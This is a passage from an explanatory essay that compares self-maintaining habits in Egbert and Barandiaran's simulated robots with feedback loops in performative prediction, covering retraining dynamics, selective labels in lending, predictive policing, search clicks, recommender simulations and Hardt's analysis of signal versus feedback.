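The next robot has two wheels and two light sensors, so its sensorimotor space has four dimensions. It moves in a square arena with a lamp at the centre, and when it leaves on one side it re-enters on the opposite side. For the first 100 units of time, a simple wiring rule drives the wheels. In the light-seeking version, light on one side slows the wheel on that side, so the robot turns towards the lamp and stops near it. A variant adds a wiggle. In the light-avoiding version the connections cross, so light on the left slows the right wheel and the robot turns away. Every 50 units of time, Egbert and Barandiaran move the robot to a random place and give it random motor speeds, so it experiences many starting conditions.

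After training, when only the nodes controlled the wheels, the light-seeking robots still tended to approach the lamp and the light-avoiding robot still tended to stay away from it. They also kept their style of movement from training. For example, the robot that had learned to wiggle towards the lamp still wiggled.

These behaviours lasted longer than the nodes would have remained effective without visits. A light-seeking robot keeps returning to the states stored in its light-seeking nodes, and each return restores some of the weight those nodes have lost. Egbert and Barandiaran therefore treat these robots as their first clear example of a self-maintaining pattern. Their explanation follows from the equations and fits the long-lasting behaviour, but they don't report a run with only the strengthening term switched off, which would have shown directly how quickly the behaviour breaks down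 without renewal.

### Patterns from random nodes

The researchers had chosen light-seeking and light-avoidance themselves, so these experiments did not show whether a habit can form that nobody selected. To test this, Egbert and Barandiaran skipped the training and filled the two-wheeled robot's memory with 5,000 nodes from 100 random walks through the four-dimensional space, with steps of at most 0.05 along each axis. The random nodes stand in for whatever gets behaviour started in an animal, such as reflexes or help from a parent.

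In each trial, the robot started from a random place with random wheel speeds and moved for 100 units of time. Egbert and Barandiaran plotted its path over the last 25 units, sorted the plots by eye, and found five recurring patterns in the robot they describe in detail. In one, it drove around the lamp in a square with rounded corners. All five kept the robot within a certain range of distances from the lamp, although the random nodes contained no information about where the lamp was. Robots with other random nodes formed habits that kept them away from the light, or habits of both kinds.

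A pattern can bring about its own end by repeating. One robot turned in a tight loop that drifted slightly closer to the lamp each time round, until it reached a region of sensorimotor space where other nodes took over.

Sorting plots by eye is crude. Decay also matters little within a single trial, because a node unvisited for 100 time units keeps about 88% of its influence. The experiment is good evidence that orderly repetition can arise from random beginnings in this kind of controller, but the light-seeking robots are better evidence that repetition can outlast decay.

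### Robots that see and robots that hear

A follow-up study, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), used a stricter version of the controller. A node stops steering the robot once its weight reaches 0, whereas the 2014 averaging rule let an isolated node keep steering after that point. In states where active nodes are sparse, the wheels change speed at random. The study also changed how the controller's motor values translate into wheel speeds, so that the controller could find both fast and slow habits without a preset pace.

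The robots shared an arena with a target that moved in a circle and slowed to a stop at the same point in each round. The target emitted light and sound, but each robot could sense only one. "Visual" robots had two directional sensors, which responded most strongly when close to the target and facing it. "Auditory" robots had two sensors that responded to how fast the target was approaching or receding, as a siren's pitch does when an ambulance passes.

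The team ran ten simulations of each kind and chose one of each to study closely because it showed a wide variety of habits, some of which the robot returned to after a gap. Other robots quickly settled into one pattern, so not every run was as varied as these two. In the visual example, one habit formed at around time 250 and did not recur until about time 1,250. A few repetitions then renewed its nodes, which lasted almost to the end of the run. In this model, a habit can apparently go unused for a long time and still survive, provided that the robot returns to it before its nodes run out.

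Both of the chosen robots habitually circled the target at a roughly constant distance, so their behavior looked the same to an observer. Their patterns in sensorimotor space were quite different, however, and the auditory robot's pattern covered a narrower range of states. The design of the sensors explains part of this difference. The visual robot's two sensors faced in different directions, so a single target could never fully stimulate both at once, and the robot's habits did not include such states.

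More surprisingly, the two kinds of robot moved differently even though their wheels were identical. Over 50 runs of each kind, the visual robots tended towards more extreme wheel speeds and faster changes of speed. If the wheels had moved at random, both kinds would have had the same distribution of speeds, so the difference came from the combination of sensors and self-reinforcement. With a given kind of sensor, some movements bring the robot back to familiar states more readily than others, and those movements become habits. A statistical comparison also found that robots of the same kind resembled each other more than they resembled robots of the other kind. Its exact figures deserve little weight, because the larger t-value (8.5) has the larger p-value (0.022) and the smaller t-value (4.7) has the smaller p-value (0.011), which is odd for two tests on the same runs. The sensors also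 differed in more than the type of signal, since the visual ones sat 36 degrees from the robot's heading and the auditory ones 90 degrees.

The team concludes that the body and the environment constrain which habits can stabilize, even though the controller contains no description of either. In the 2014 study, Egbert and Barandiaran had also identified the robot's history as a constraint, because once a habit has formed, fewer others can form. A robot that always avoids the lamp, for example, never reaches the brightly lit states in which a light-seeking habit could begin.

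### Decay, renewal and surroundings

Decay makes a habit precarious. Without it, a stored pattern of movement would persist whether or not the robot repeated it. The −1 term in the equation represents this decay and corresponds to the regrowing grass. It applies to every node at every moment, including the nodes of the habit that the robot is currently performing.

The node weights in the model decay, and only the robot's behaviour renews them. A node lasts if and only if the robot regularly comes close to the state stored in that node, and whether the robot does so depends largely on the nodes. From these two dependencies, the 2022 study concludes that nodes and behaviour enable each other as a cell's membrane and metabolism do, though it leaves a detailed analysis of closure to other work.

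Thompson's test for closure is to stop one process and see which others stop, and it gives the same result for this version of the controller. If the robot could no longer move through the relevant states, the weights of the nodes would fall to 0. If someone deleted the nodes, the wheels would start to move at random. The corresponding question about a deployed model is what would happen to its parameters if people stopped responding to its predictions.

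A habit also needs suitable surroundings. If someone removed the lamp from a light-seeking robot's arena, the sensors would no longer deliver the readings that lead from one node to the next, so the robot would stop visiting the nodes and they would fade. Egbert and Barandiaran therefore argue that the habit is more than the nodes. It includes the repeated movement and extends into the body and the environment. They compare it to the convection cells that form in a heated fluid and vanish when the heat source is gone. Similarly, a person's habit of checking a phone on waking would end without a phone within reach.

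*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* gives three reasons why the nodes are not a stored model of the world like the one in an ordinary predictive system. The nodes stand only for the movements they help to produce, the robot cannot consult them without acting on them, and no other part of the system reads them. The second reason does not apply to researchers, who can examine the nodes without the robot moving. In the 2014 study, Egbert and Barandiaran froze a set of nodes and plotted the movements they would produce from any starting state. Engineers on a platform that predicts watch time routinely do the same kind of offline analysis when they run a model on logged data before it has affected any viewer.

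### A habit with no other needs

The simulated robots cannot starve or break down, and no state of the arena is better for them than any other. The only needs in the model are the conditions a habit requires to continue. If the lamp were a charging station, a light-avoiding habit would renew itself just as reliably while the battery ran down.

Egbert and Barandiaran deliberately left reward and punishment out of their model. Earlier computer models of habit usually included a separate reward signal, which strengthens a response according to its results. Such a signal would have hidden how far the form of the controller, the body and the environment determines which patterns stabilize, which is what they wanted to study. They also accept that a habit can harm the organism that has it. In 2014 they planned to add bodily variables such as blood sugar to study how unhealthy habits form and how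 people might change them, with diabetes as a practical case. The 2022 study mentions a related model that links the needs of a living body with those of a habit.

*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* gives a more ambitious answer, that the habit already has a need. The paper distinguishes solving a problem from having one. A self-driving car that takes a hungry passenger to a restaurant solves the passenger's problem but has none of its own. A bacterium that swims towards food solves a problem it has itself. On this account, the simulated habit also has a problem, because it persists only if the robot keeps performing it. Its norms concern only its own persistence, and the paper treats this as enough for a basic sense of having a problem.

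Egbert and Barandiaran's own comparison suggests an objection to this answer. Convection cells in a pan of hot water also last only under certain conditions, yet few people would say that the water has problems of its own. If lasting only under certain conditions is enough for a pattern to have norms, then norms are everywhere. One reply is that the robot acts to restore its pattern after a disturbance, since the pull towards stored states brings it back to familiar ones. But convection cells also re-form after someone stirs the water, so the reply needs some further difference between them and the robot.

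Di Paolo and colleagues would look for that difference in the network, where schemes support one another and the agent adjusts them to keep the whole together. The robots do not demonstrate this. Several habits can coexist in one robot, and one can replace another, but nothing in the controller works to preserve the collection. Egbert and Barandiaran leave open whether autonomy requires a self-regulating set of habits or only one, and the 2022 study identifies maintaining a whole network as future work. The simulation therefore supports the claim that one pattern of behaviour can maintain itself, but the claim that norms arise from the mutual support of schemes still rests on philosophical argument.

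The 2022 team also concedes that its robots have no real body at stake. In the simulation, the mapping from sensing to movement is precarious because it fades without use. Programmers chose how fast the weights fall and how much a visit restores, so they decided how often a robot must repeat a habit to keep it. The retraining loop also runs on rules that outsiders wrote, but its loss function ranks models by their error, whereas the robot's weight equation only counts visits and does not rank circling the lamp above avoiding it.

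## Whether deployment, data and retraining form a closed circuit

Each part of the simulated robot's loop has a plausible counterpart on the platform that predicts watch time. This pairing is an inference from the definitions used for each system.

| Role in the loop | Simulated robot | Video platform |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | The wheels move the robot | The platform displays videos according to its predictions |
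| Sensing | The light sensors produce readings | The platform logs how long people watch |
| Changeable medium | Weighted nodes steer later movement | The stored log and the model's parameters determine later displays |
| Surroundings | An arena with a lamp | Viewers with tastes of their own |

The circle as a whole fits well, but the individual parts fit less well.

The robot runs two loops. Its sensor readings continually select the nodes that steer the wheels, while its movements slowly renew those nodes. The basic theory of performative prediction includes only the slow loop. Between rounds of retraining, the model stays fixed and each viewer's record is an independent draw from the same distribution, so nothing a viewer does affects what the platform displays next. Many real platforms also have a fast loop, because they use the last few videos someone watched to choose the next one.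 The theory includes the effects of that loop in the distribution map without modeling the loop itself.

The changeable media also differ in that the robot's nodes decay unless visited, whereas a model's parameters are stored in a file and stay the same whether or not anyone watches a video.

### The fixed point and the definition of habit

A performatively stable model satisfies θ = G(θ), where G stands for deploying a model and retraining on the resulting data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, split this equation in two. They describe the population by its current data distribution d. A transition map Tr takes that distribution and the newly deployed model and returns the next distribution. A distribution and a model form a stable pair if

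$$d_S = \mathrm{Tr}(d_S;\theta_S), \qquad \theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_S}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The equation on the left means that people keep behaving the same way as long as the model stays in place. The one on the right means that retraining returns the same model as long as people keep behaving that way. Together they come close to Barandiaran's definition of habit, in which a way of acting is coupled to the mechanism behind it.

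The two equations also admit cases that no enactive philosopher would accept. A model that predicts the return of Halley's comet satisfies both, because retraining on an unchanged orbit gives the same model. When deployment does not change the data (zero sensitivity), every model that fits its data best is stable, and there is no loop. A model can also satisfy the equations without being able to recover from a disturbance, as the stable model θ = −1 does in the example with the outcome 1 + 2θ. Egbert and Barandiaran's robot, by contrast, returned to its oscillation after they moved it.

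A stable model resembles a habit only if feedback is strong enough for the data to depend on the model, and retraining leads back to the model after a disturbance. These conditions are in tension because the convergence theorem guarantees a return only when feedback is weak.

Thompson's test for closure is stricter than either demand. It requires that stopping one process stops the next, and on a video platform only two of the four links meet that condition. If viewers stop watching, the log receives no new entries, and if the platform stops logging, retraining has no new data. The links from retraining to deployment and from deployment to viewing fail the test. If the engineers stop retraining, the old model still chooses videos, and if they take the model down and list the videos alphabetically, people will still watch some of them.

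### Retraining in rounds

The robot's weights change continuously, whereas engineers retrain every night or every month. When feedback is weak, this makes little difference to where the loop ends up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a procedure in which engineers adjust the model slightly and redeploy it after every response. If the sensitivity is below the limit in the convergence theorem and the random variation in the data is bounded, this procedure approaches the same stable model as occasional retraining. Engineers can also collect more responses before each successive deployment, which requires fewer deployments but more data overall and works better when feedback is strong.

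For some self-defeating predictions, however, whether the loop settles at all depends on the retraining schedule. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the time for a route. The journey would take 30 minutes with a forecast of zero, and each minute added to the forecast keeps enough drivers away to shorten it by two minutes. A forecast of 10 minutes comes true, because 30 − 2 × 10 = 10, but a forecast of 11 produces a journey of 8 minutes. If the service uses each journey time as its next forecast, the following journeys take 14, 2 and 26 minutes, and the error doubles each time. If it instead moves its forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest journey time, its forecasts are 11, 10.7 and 10.49, and they approach 10.

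The drivers and the road are the same in both versions, but the pattern lasts only in the one with small steps. When a prediction is so self-fulfilling that each unit of it adds more than one unit to the outcome, every step, however small, leads away from the resting point.

### Seeing only what the model selects

Turning one's head at the kerb changes which cars one sees but does not move the traffic. Many deployed models similarly determine which outcomes people can observe, apart from any effect they have on the outcomes themselves. For example, a bank has the details of every applicant but learns whether someone repays only if it lends them money. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

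*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how far selective labels can lead retraining astray. In its example, 90% of applicants have x = −1 and 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model gives each applicant the score θx and turns it into a predicted chance of repayment, which is 50% at a score of 0 and rises with the score. The parameter θ can be anywhere from 0 to a limit B, and the bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 0.

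Raising θ raises the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it for the large one. On complete data the best choice is therefore θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance for everybody. But if the bank deploys any positive θ, it lends only to the small group. Everyone in that group repays, so the best θ on these records is the largest one allowed, B. If B is large, the model predicts almost certain default for the large group. The bank never lends to that group, so it collects no records that could contradict this prediction.

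The loop in this example closes only through what the bank sees, because the applicants' behaviour does not depend on the model. Starting from θ = 0, the bank lends to everyone, sees everyone repay, and stays at 0. The starting point therefore determines which of two resting points the bank reaches, much as a robot's first habits limit which others can form. The example is contrived, since a model with a single parameter cannot predict high repayment for both groups at once. But it proves that training only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the right answer as the permitted range allows, even without performativity.

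Selection also makes new data depend more closely on deployment than was the case on the video platform. People can watch videos that no model recommended, but a bank that stops lending gets no new repayment records.

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose uses knowledge from outside the loop. The bank has to know a range that contains each rejected applicant's chance of repayment, and for these applicants it trains on a loss that allows for the worst case in the range. They prove that one round of such training lands close to the model that complete data would give. For a linear model, the distance is at most

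$$\frac{R}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)\,(u-l)\big]$$

In this bound, l and u are the ends of the range, O is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, R limits the size of an applicant's features, and γ is the curvature of the loss. The bound shrinks if the bank rejects fewer people or knows more about those it rejects. If the bank knows nothing about them, the range runs from 0 to 1 and the bound depends on the rejection rate alone. In the paper's simulated lending experiments, this method performed almost as well as retraining with every label.

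### A population that remembers

A lamp is unaffected by where the robot has been, but viewers and borrowers remember, and Brown and colleagues show that this can destabilize a loop that would otherwise settle. In their example, the outcome is 1, plus ε times the previous outcome, plus ε times the prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, so each prediction is 1 plus 2ε times the one before. With ε = 0.6, the gap between successive predictions grows by a fifth in each round, whereas it would shrink by two fifths if the outcome did not depend on the previous outcome.

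Their general theorem guarantees convergence if ε is below 1/(1 + β/γ), where β is the smoothness of the loss. For the squared loss, this bound is ½, half the limit for a population without memory.

Memory can also calm a loop. Another of their models has the population move only part of the way, a fraction δ, towards the response that the new model would eventually bring about:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta) = (1-\delta)\,d + \delta\,D(\theta)$$

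The population stops changing only when d equals D(θ), so the stable models are the same as they would be without memory, but the path to them can be quite different. If the drivers in the navigation example adjust by only a tenth in each round, the service can retrain fully every time and its forecasts are again 11, 10.7 and 10.49, because slow adjustment by the drivers has the same effect as cautious retraining by the service.

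People learn about a new model at different times. Brown and colleagues simulated this with three groups of loan applicants, each a copy of the credit records from Perdomo and colleagues' simulated bank. One group reacted to the current model, another to the previous one, and the slowest to the one before that. At a medium strength of reaction, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, but the difference later disappeared. Except at the strongest reaction they tried, the model became accurate long before it stopped changing, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would have concluded too early that the loop had settled.

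Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo do not assume such a map and let the data depend on all earlier models in any way. They settle for a stable sequence of models, meaning that no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. The sequence may never return to the same model, so it resembles a habit less closely than a stable pair does.

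### Clicks on search results

The loops discussed so far are ones that researchers specified themselves. On a real platform, the easiest link to measure is from display to response, because a researcher can change the display at random and count what people do. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did this for web search without help from the search companies. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page in about 40 milliseconds, before it became visible. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. From September 2023 to January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Nearly 99% of them were on Google.

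Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one position, a 44% drop. Participants do not seem to have noticed the swap. Moving the result down two positions reduced its clicks by more than half. On the roughly 3% of pages that had a shopping box, advertisements, boxes and a demotion by one position together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

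In every arrangement, the result in first position received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues infer that all the rankings they tried were close to performatively stable. An engineer who sorted the results by raw clicks would mostly have kept whichever order the extension had imposed. But clicks evidently depend on the result as well as its position, since Google's own top result attracted more clicks in first position than the second or third result did when placed there.

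This is strong evidence about how display affects response, because it comes from real people doing their ordinary searches. The participants were people the researchers had invited personally, including acquaintances, so they may not be typical. However, in its case against Google, the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size in Britain for a shift of two positions.

However, the experiment does not test the other half of the loop, because nobody retrained a ranking on these clicks. The analysis also assumes that one search does not affect the next, which excludes memory. Search companies can use well-studied methods to correct their logs for position before training on them, so the feedback in their actual loops may be much weaker than one would expect from these numbers. Users' reactions to worse results also set a limit. An earlier experiment on Bing, which figured in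 the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because people were sensitive to the drop in quality.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, who then record more crime where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. The proportion of red balls is the system's estimate of area A's share of crime.

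If both areas have the same crime rate, the estimate settles at a random value, not necessarily one half, whose distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the officer would find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the officer is sure to end up going only to B in the long run.

That result assumes that the records contain only what officers discover. Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run split for mixed records. Putting the rates of 10% and 11% into their formula shows how much depends on the mixture:

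| Weight of residents' reports in the records | Long-run share of patrols for area A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% (no feedback) | 48% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasize that crime reports weaken the feedback but cannot remove it. The remaining distortion is larger when the areas differ more. If crime rates are 10% in area A and 30% in area B, and reports and patrol discoveries are weighted equally, area A gets about 18% of the patrols when it should get 25%. But runaway feedback occurs only in a loop that receives no outside information, and a small amount is enough to prevent it. The calculation also assumes that residents of both areas report crime in proportion to its true rate, which may be too optimistic about real records.

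The urn never loses a ball, so it has no counterpart to the decay of the robot's nodes. PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used, does include decay. It models crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Each recorded incident raises the predicted rate for its area, and the increase then fades exponentially, so an area stays a hot spot only while new incidents keep entering the records.

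This system is the closest to the robot of those discussed here. If officers are the only source of records and they stop patrolling a hot spot, the records stop, the prediction falls to its background level, and the software does not send them back. The link from updating to deployment, which was weak on the video platform, holds in this case, but residents' reports weaken it because they add records that don't depend on patrols.

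In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested PredPol's method on drug crime in Oakland in a simulation that used real police records and an artificial population of likely drug users based on public health surveys. As Ensign and colleagues summarize the result, the predictions drifted well away from the true crime rate and sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. The simulation shows what the method would do with such data if officers followed it, but not what actually happened in Oakland.

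### Simulated shoppers and listeners

Simulations of recommender systems can cover the whole loop, including the retraining that the search experiment left out. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. It then simulated two more years of these people's choices with eight recommenders, which were retrained every month. The adoption rate set how often the simulated users picked from the recommended list of 20 items, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

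On the Amazon data, following recommendations made purchases more concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the coefficient rose from 0.71 to 0.95 as the adoption rate (how often people follow recommendations) went from 0 to 1. For three of the recommenders, the overlap between different customers' purchases more than doubled. On the Last.fm data the changes were much smaller, and the overlap rose by at most 15%. ItemKNN, which suggests items similar to those a user already has, made listeners slightly less alike. The strength of the loop therefore depends on the algorithm and the catalogue as well as on the adoption rate.

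Barlacchi and colleagues also report that each person's own choices became less varied over time at every adoption rate, and they attribute this to the feedback loop. But it also happened at an adoption rate of 0, when no simulated customer ever followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused it there. A likelier cause is the rule for independent choices, which creates a small feedback loop of its own because people draw 40% of their options from items popular overall and 40% from those they have chosen most often before. The measure may also contribute, since a person with few purchases has rarely bought anything twice and so counts as having varied tastes.

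The differences between adoption rates are better evidence of what recommendations add, though only for simulated people. An earlier simulation by Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt (2018) likewise found, in the words of its title, that such confounding "increases homogeneity and decreases utility". The two studies are not fully independent, because Barlacchi and colleagues took their model of how people choose partly from this line of work.

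The simulation also contains a kind of forgetting. After the first year, the recommenders trained only on the latest twelve months of choices, plus a fixed block of real data from the beginning. Purchases that nobody repeated dropped out of the training data, much as the robot's nodes fade without visits. But the researchers introduced the twelve-month limit to save computing time, and the fixed block was never dropped.

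### The radicalization that did not happen

A sceptic can object that simple models of this kind predict larger effects than have been observed. Suppose that each click on a political video brings up slightly more extreme ones, and that watching those makes a person's taste slightly more extreme. If nothing opposes this, most users of a large platform should soon reach one extreme or another. Recommenders have run on such platforms for many years, and no rapid, general radicalization has followed.

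The objection is a good one against models in which feedback is strong and nothing else influences people, but the field evidence on weaker effects is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Andrew Guess, Jonathan Nagler and Joshua Tucker that found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes, and a 2020 audit of YouTube in which chains of recommendations led to more extreme content. The two findings are compatible, since people can see more extreme material without changing their minds, or can decline to follow the chain. In shopping and music, some experiments found that recommendations broadened what individuals chose, while others, including one on Spotify, found that they narrowed it.

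The policing model suggests that outside information can keep a loop from running away even when the loop distorts behaviour. In that model, giving residents' reports a weight of only 10% kept more than a third of the patrols in the area that would otherwise have lost them all. Viewers also get information from friends, work and television, and they have tastes that no platform gave them. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, sales became more concentrated at first and then levelled off. A real recommender loop is probably open to outside influence in the same way, and it can have a large effect on what people click, like the one in the search experiment, but only a small effect on what they come to want.

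## What holds a stable model in place

The convergence theorem gives conditions under which retraining settles, but it does not show whether the resting point stays in place because of something outside the loop, like the residents' reports in the policing model, or because of the loop's own activity. Hardt's July 2026 analysis separates the two contributions in a formula simple enough to work by hand.

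### The signal and the echo

In the watch-time example, the stable signal contributed a fixed 4 minutes. Hardt's general version splits that contribution into a signal f\*, with one value for each video, and a strength α. The average outcome for a video x under the deployed model f is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x] = \alpha f^*(x) + \beta f(x)$$

where β is the feedback strength. Under squared error, the best prediction for each video is its average watch time, so retraining returns exactly the right-hand side:

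$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t$$

A model that retraining leaves unchanged must satisfy f = αf\* + βf, which gives

$$f_{PS} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\, f^*$$

Subtracting this from both sides of the recursion shows that the gap to the stable point is multiplied by β in each round. This holds however deployment changes the mix of videos and viewers in the log, as long as every video still gets some views and its average follows the formula. The result improves on the earlier theory, in which a shift in the mix counts towards the sensitivity.

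Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and a video's signal is 10 minutes. Hardt uses the same proportions to illustrate a click that is 10% item quality and 90% display ranking. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. The prediction passes 9 minutes in round 22 and comes within 1% of 10 in round 44, which takes about six weeks with nightly retraining and more than three and a half years with monthly retraining. Retraining therefore converges to the full signal, even though the signal directly supplies only 1 of the 10 minutes and the deployed prediction supplies the other 9.

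Without the signal, continued retraining lowers the prediction to 9 minutes, then 8.1, then 7.29. It loses a tenth each round and is below 1 minute after 22 rounds. The stable point therefore depends on the external signal. Unlike the robot's nodes, the prediction decays only when the engineers retrain.

After the signal disappears, all predictions shrink by the same proportion, so the videos keep their order until the differences are too small to tell from sampling error. A platform that uses its model only to rank videos would not notice the change at first.

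Engineers can estimate both contributions without removing anything if they do it while the predictions are still changing. The predictions in the watch-time example were 10, 9 and 8.5. The second change is half the first, so the feedback strength is 0.5, and the signal is 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 minutes. Hardt shows that the same calculation works for models with many parameters if the engineers observe enough independent changes. The predictions no longer change at the stable point, which is why the log there showed no sign of feedback.

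### What a penalty adds

With regularization, here a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the best prediction for an average outcome m is no longer m but m/(1 + δ), so each round of retraining divides by 1 + δ:

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}, \qquad f_\delta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\, f^*$$

The gap is now multiplied by β/(1 + δ) each round, so for positive feedback the loop settles whenever β is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty can therefore stabilize the loop at any feedback strength. In the earlier example, the outcome 1 + 2θ and the penalty 2θ² give β = 2 and δ = 2, so the loop settles at 1/(1 + 2 − 2) = 1.

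This stability makes the predictions less accurate. With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the prediction for the 10-minute video settles at 5 minutes, and people who see the video placed according to that prediction watch for 5.5. Hardt proposes restoring the scale afterwards by multiplying the settled prediction by (1 + δ − β)/(1 − β), which is 2 here and gives back the 10 minutes.

When β is above 1, that correction is negative. The stable point of the original, unpenalized loss is then α/(1 − β) times the signal, which is a negative multiple, so it ranks the videos from worst to best. The penalized loop settles on the right order because it converges to a different point. This benefits a platform that wants good rankings, and it fits Hardt's view that the penalty serves to control the model's influence rather than, as textbooks have it, to help the model generalize.

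### A linear loop without a signal

The table lists what the recursion gives at each feedback strength. The signal, where present, adds 1 minute per round, and there is no penalty.

| Feedback strength | Signal present | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 2 minutes | Halves each round |
| 0.9 | Settles at 10 minutes | Loses a tenth each round |
| 1 | Gains 1 minute each round | Stays wherever it is |
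| 1.1 | Grows ever faster | Gains a tenth each round |

At a feedback strength of exactly 1, any prediction persists without a signal. If someone changes it from 10 to 7, it stays at 7. Nothing restores it, so it isn't much like a habit. Above 1, every prediction except zero grows without limit unless a penalty stops it, and a penalty strong enough to do that makes the prediction fade to zero.

No choice of β and δ avoids this. Without a signal, the rule is proportional, so doubling the prediction doubles what retraining returns. If 10 minutes is a resting point, so are 20 and 10.1, and retraining will not return a prediction nudged to 10.1 back to 10. In a linear loop, a nonzero resting point can therefore persist without the signal or be restored after a nudge, but not both.

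### A response with a threshold

A curved response can do both. The following example is an invented one, not Hardt's, and its numbers come from no real platform. A model predicts the chance f that a viewer clicks on a video, the platform gives the video prominence according to f, and the chance of a click is then

$$g(f) = \frac{f^2}{f^2 + 0.16}$$

Suppose a recommender predicts a click rate f for a video, and g(f) is the average click rate the video gets when that prediction is deployed. A faint recommendation has hardly any effect on clicks, a strong one has a large effect, and extra prominence beyond that adds little. With squared error, retraining returns g(f). A video with a prediction of 0 gets no clicks, so retraining returns 0 again, and the data contain no signal that would correct the prediction.

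The resting points solve f = f²/(f² + 0.16). One is 0, and dividing by f leaves f² − f + 0.16 = 0, which gives the other two, 0.2 and 0.8. Near 0.8 the curve has a slope of 0.4, so each round removes 60% of a small error. Near 0.2 the slope is 1.6, so small errors grow. This makes 0.2 the threshold between starting values that move toward 0.8 and those that move toward 0. For example, a start at 0.3 leads to 0.36, 0.45, 0.56, 0.66, 0.73 and eventually 0.8, while a start at 0.15 leads to 0.12, 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and eventually 0.

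The value 0.8 is self-supported. It persists with no signal, and if someone pushes it down to 0.7, successive retrainings raise it to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.79. It still depends on its surroundings, because it needs viewers who respond to prominence in this way, as the robot's habit needed a lamp.

The resting points at 0, 0.2 and 0.8 all meet the formal definition of a performatively stable model, even though the slightest error at the threshold leads away from it. Farina and Perdomo motivate that definition by noting that engineers who retrain a stable model have no incentive to change it. This is true at all three points, and also of the 10 minutes that disappear when the signal does. The definition was not designed to explain what holds a point in place.

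A temporary signal can move this loop permanently. Suppose a campaign makes 5% of viewers click on the video whatever the platform does, while the rest respond as before. The prediction rises from 0 to 0.19 after fifteen rounds and 0.23 after sixteen. If the campaign stops after fifteen rounds, the prediction falls back to 0, but if it stops after sixteen, the prediction climbs to 0.8 and stays there. A campaign that makes only 4% of viewers click never raises the prediction past about 0.06, however long it runs.

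Ecologists call this pattern hysteresis, in which a shift persists after the change that caused it is undone. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) review the standard cases in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*. In some shallow lakes, water plants keep the water clear, which lets them grow, while algae keep it murky, which shades the plants out. Adding nutrients can tip such a lake from clear to murky, and returning the nutrients to their earlier level may not bring the plants back. For a broad class of models, mathematicians have proved that two separate resting states require a positive feedback loop, a closed chain of effects that amplifies a disturbance. Such a loop is not sufficient, however. The linear platform has positive feedback at every β above 0 but never more than one isolated resting point, because a straight line that does not coincide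 with the diagonal crosses it at most once.

A curve in how people respond is not enough to hold a model in place either. Hardt shows that if the probability of a click is an S-shaped function of the signal plus β times the deployed score, and the engineers train with the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes, the scores follow the same linear recursion as before. The loss uses the same S-curve to convert scores into probabilities, so the two curves cancel.

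This applies to the invented example as well. Suppose the model produced a score, the platform ranked by that score, and the loss turned scores into chances by the formula g. Retraining would then return every score unchanged, and the threshold and the self-supported 0.8 would disappear, leaving the flat table. So the 0.8 depends on the engineers' decision to deploy predicted chances trained with squared error, as well as on the viewers' curve. The engineers could remove it without anyone's taste changing.

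### Interests that run away

Hardt's signal stays fixed while the model learns, an assumption that earlier work had dropped. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a viewer's interest in an item as a number, large and positive for keen interest and negative for dislike, that changes each time the system shows the item. The interest is called weakly degenerate if its distance from the starting level eventually exceeds any given bound, and strongly degenerate if, for any bound, the distance eventually stays above it.

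Their conditions concern an item that the system goes on showing forever. Interest is weakly degenerate if there is some level above which a further rise always remains possible and below which a further fall does (there is also a technical continuity condition). It is strongly degenerate if, in addition, single steps are bounded and, far from the middle, the average step points outwards by at least some fixed amount. In the simplest case, without randomness, interest follows

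$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

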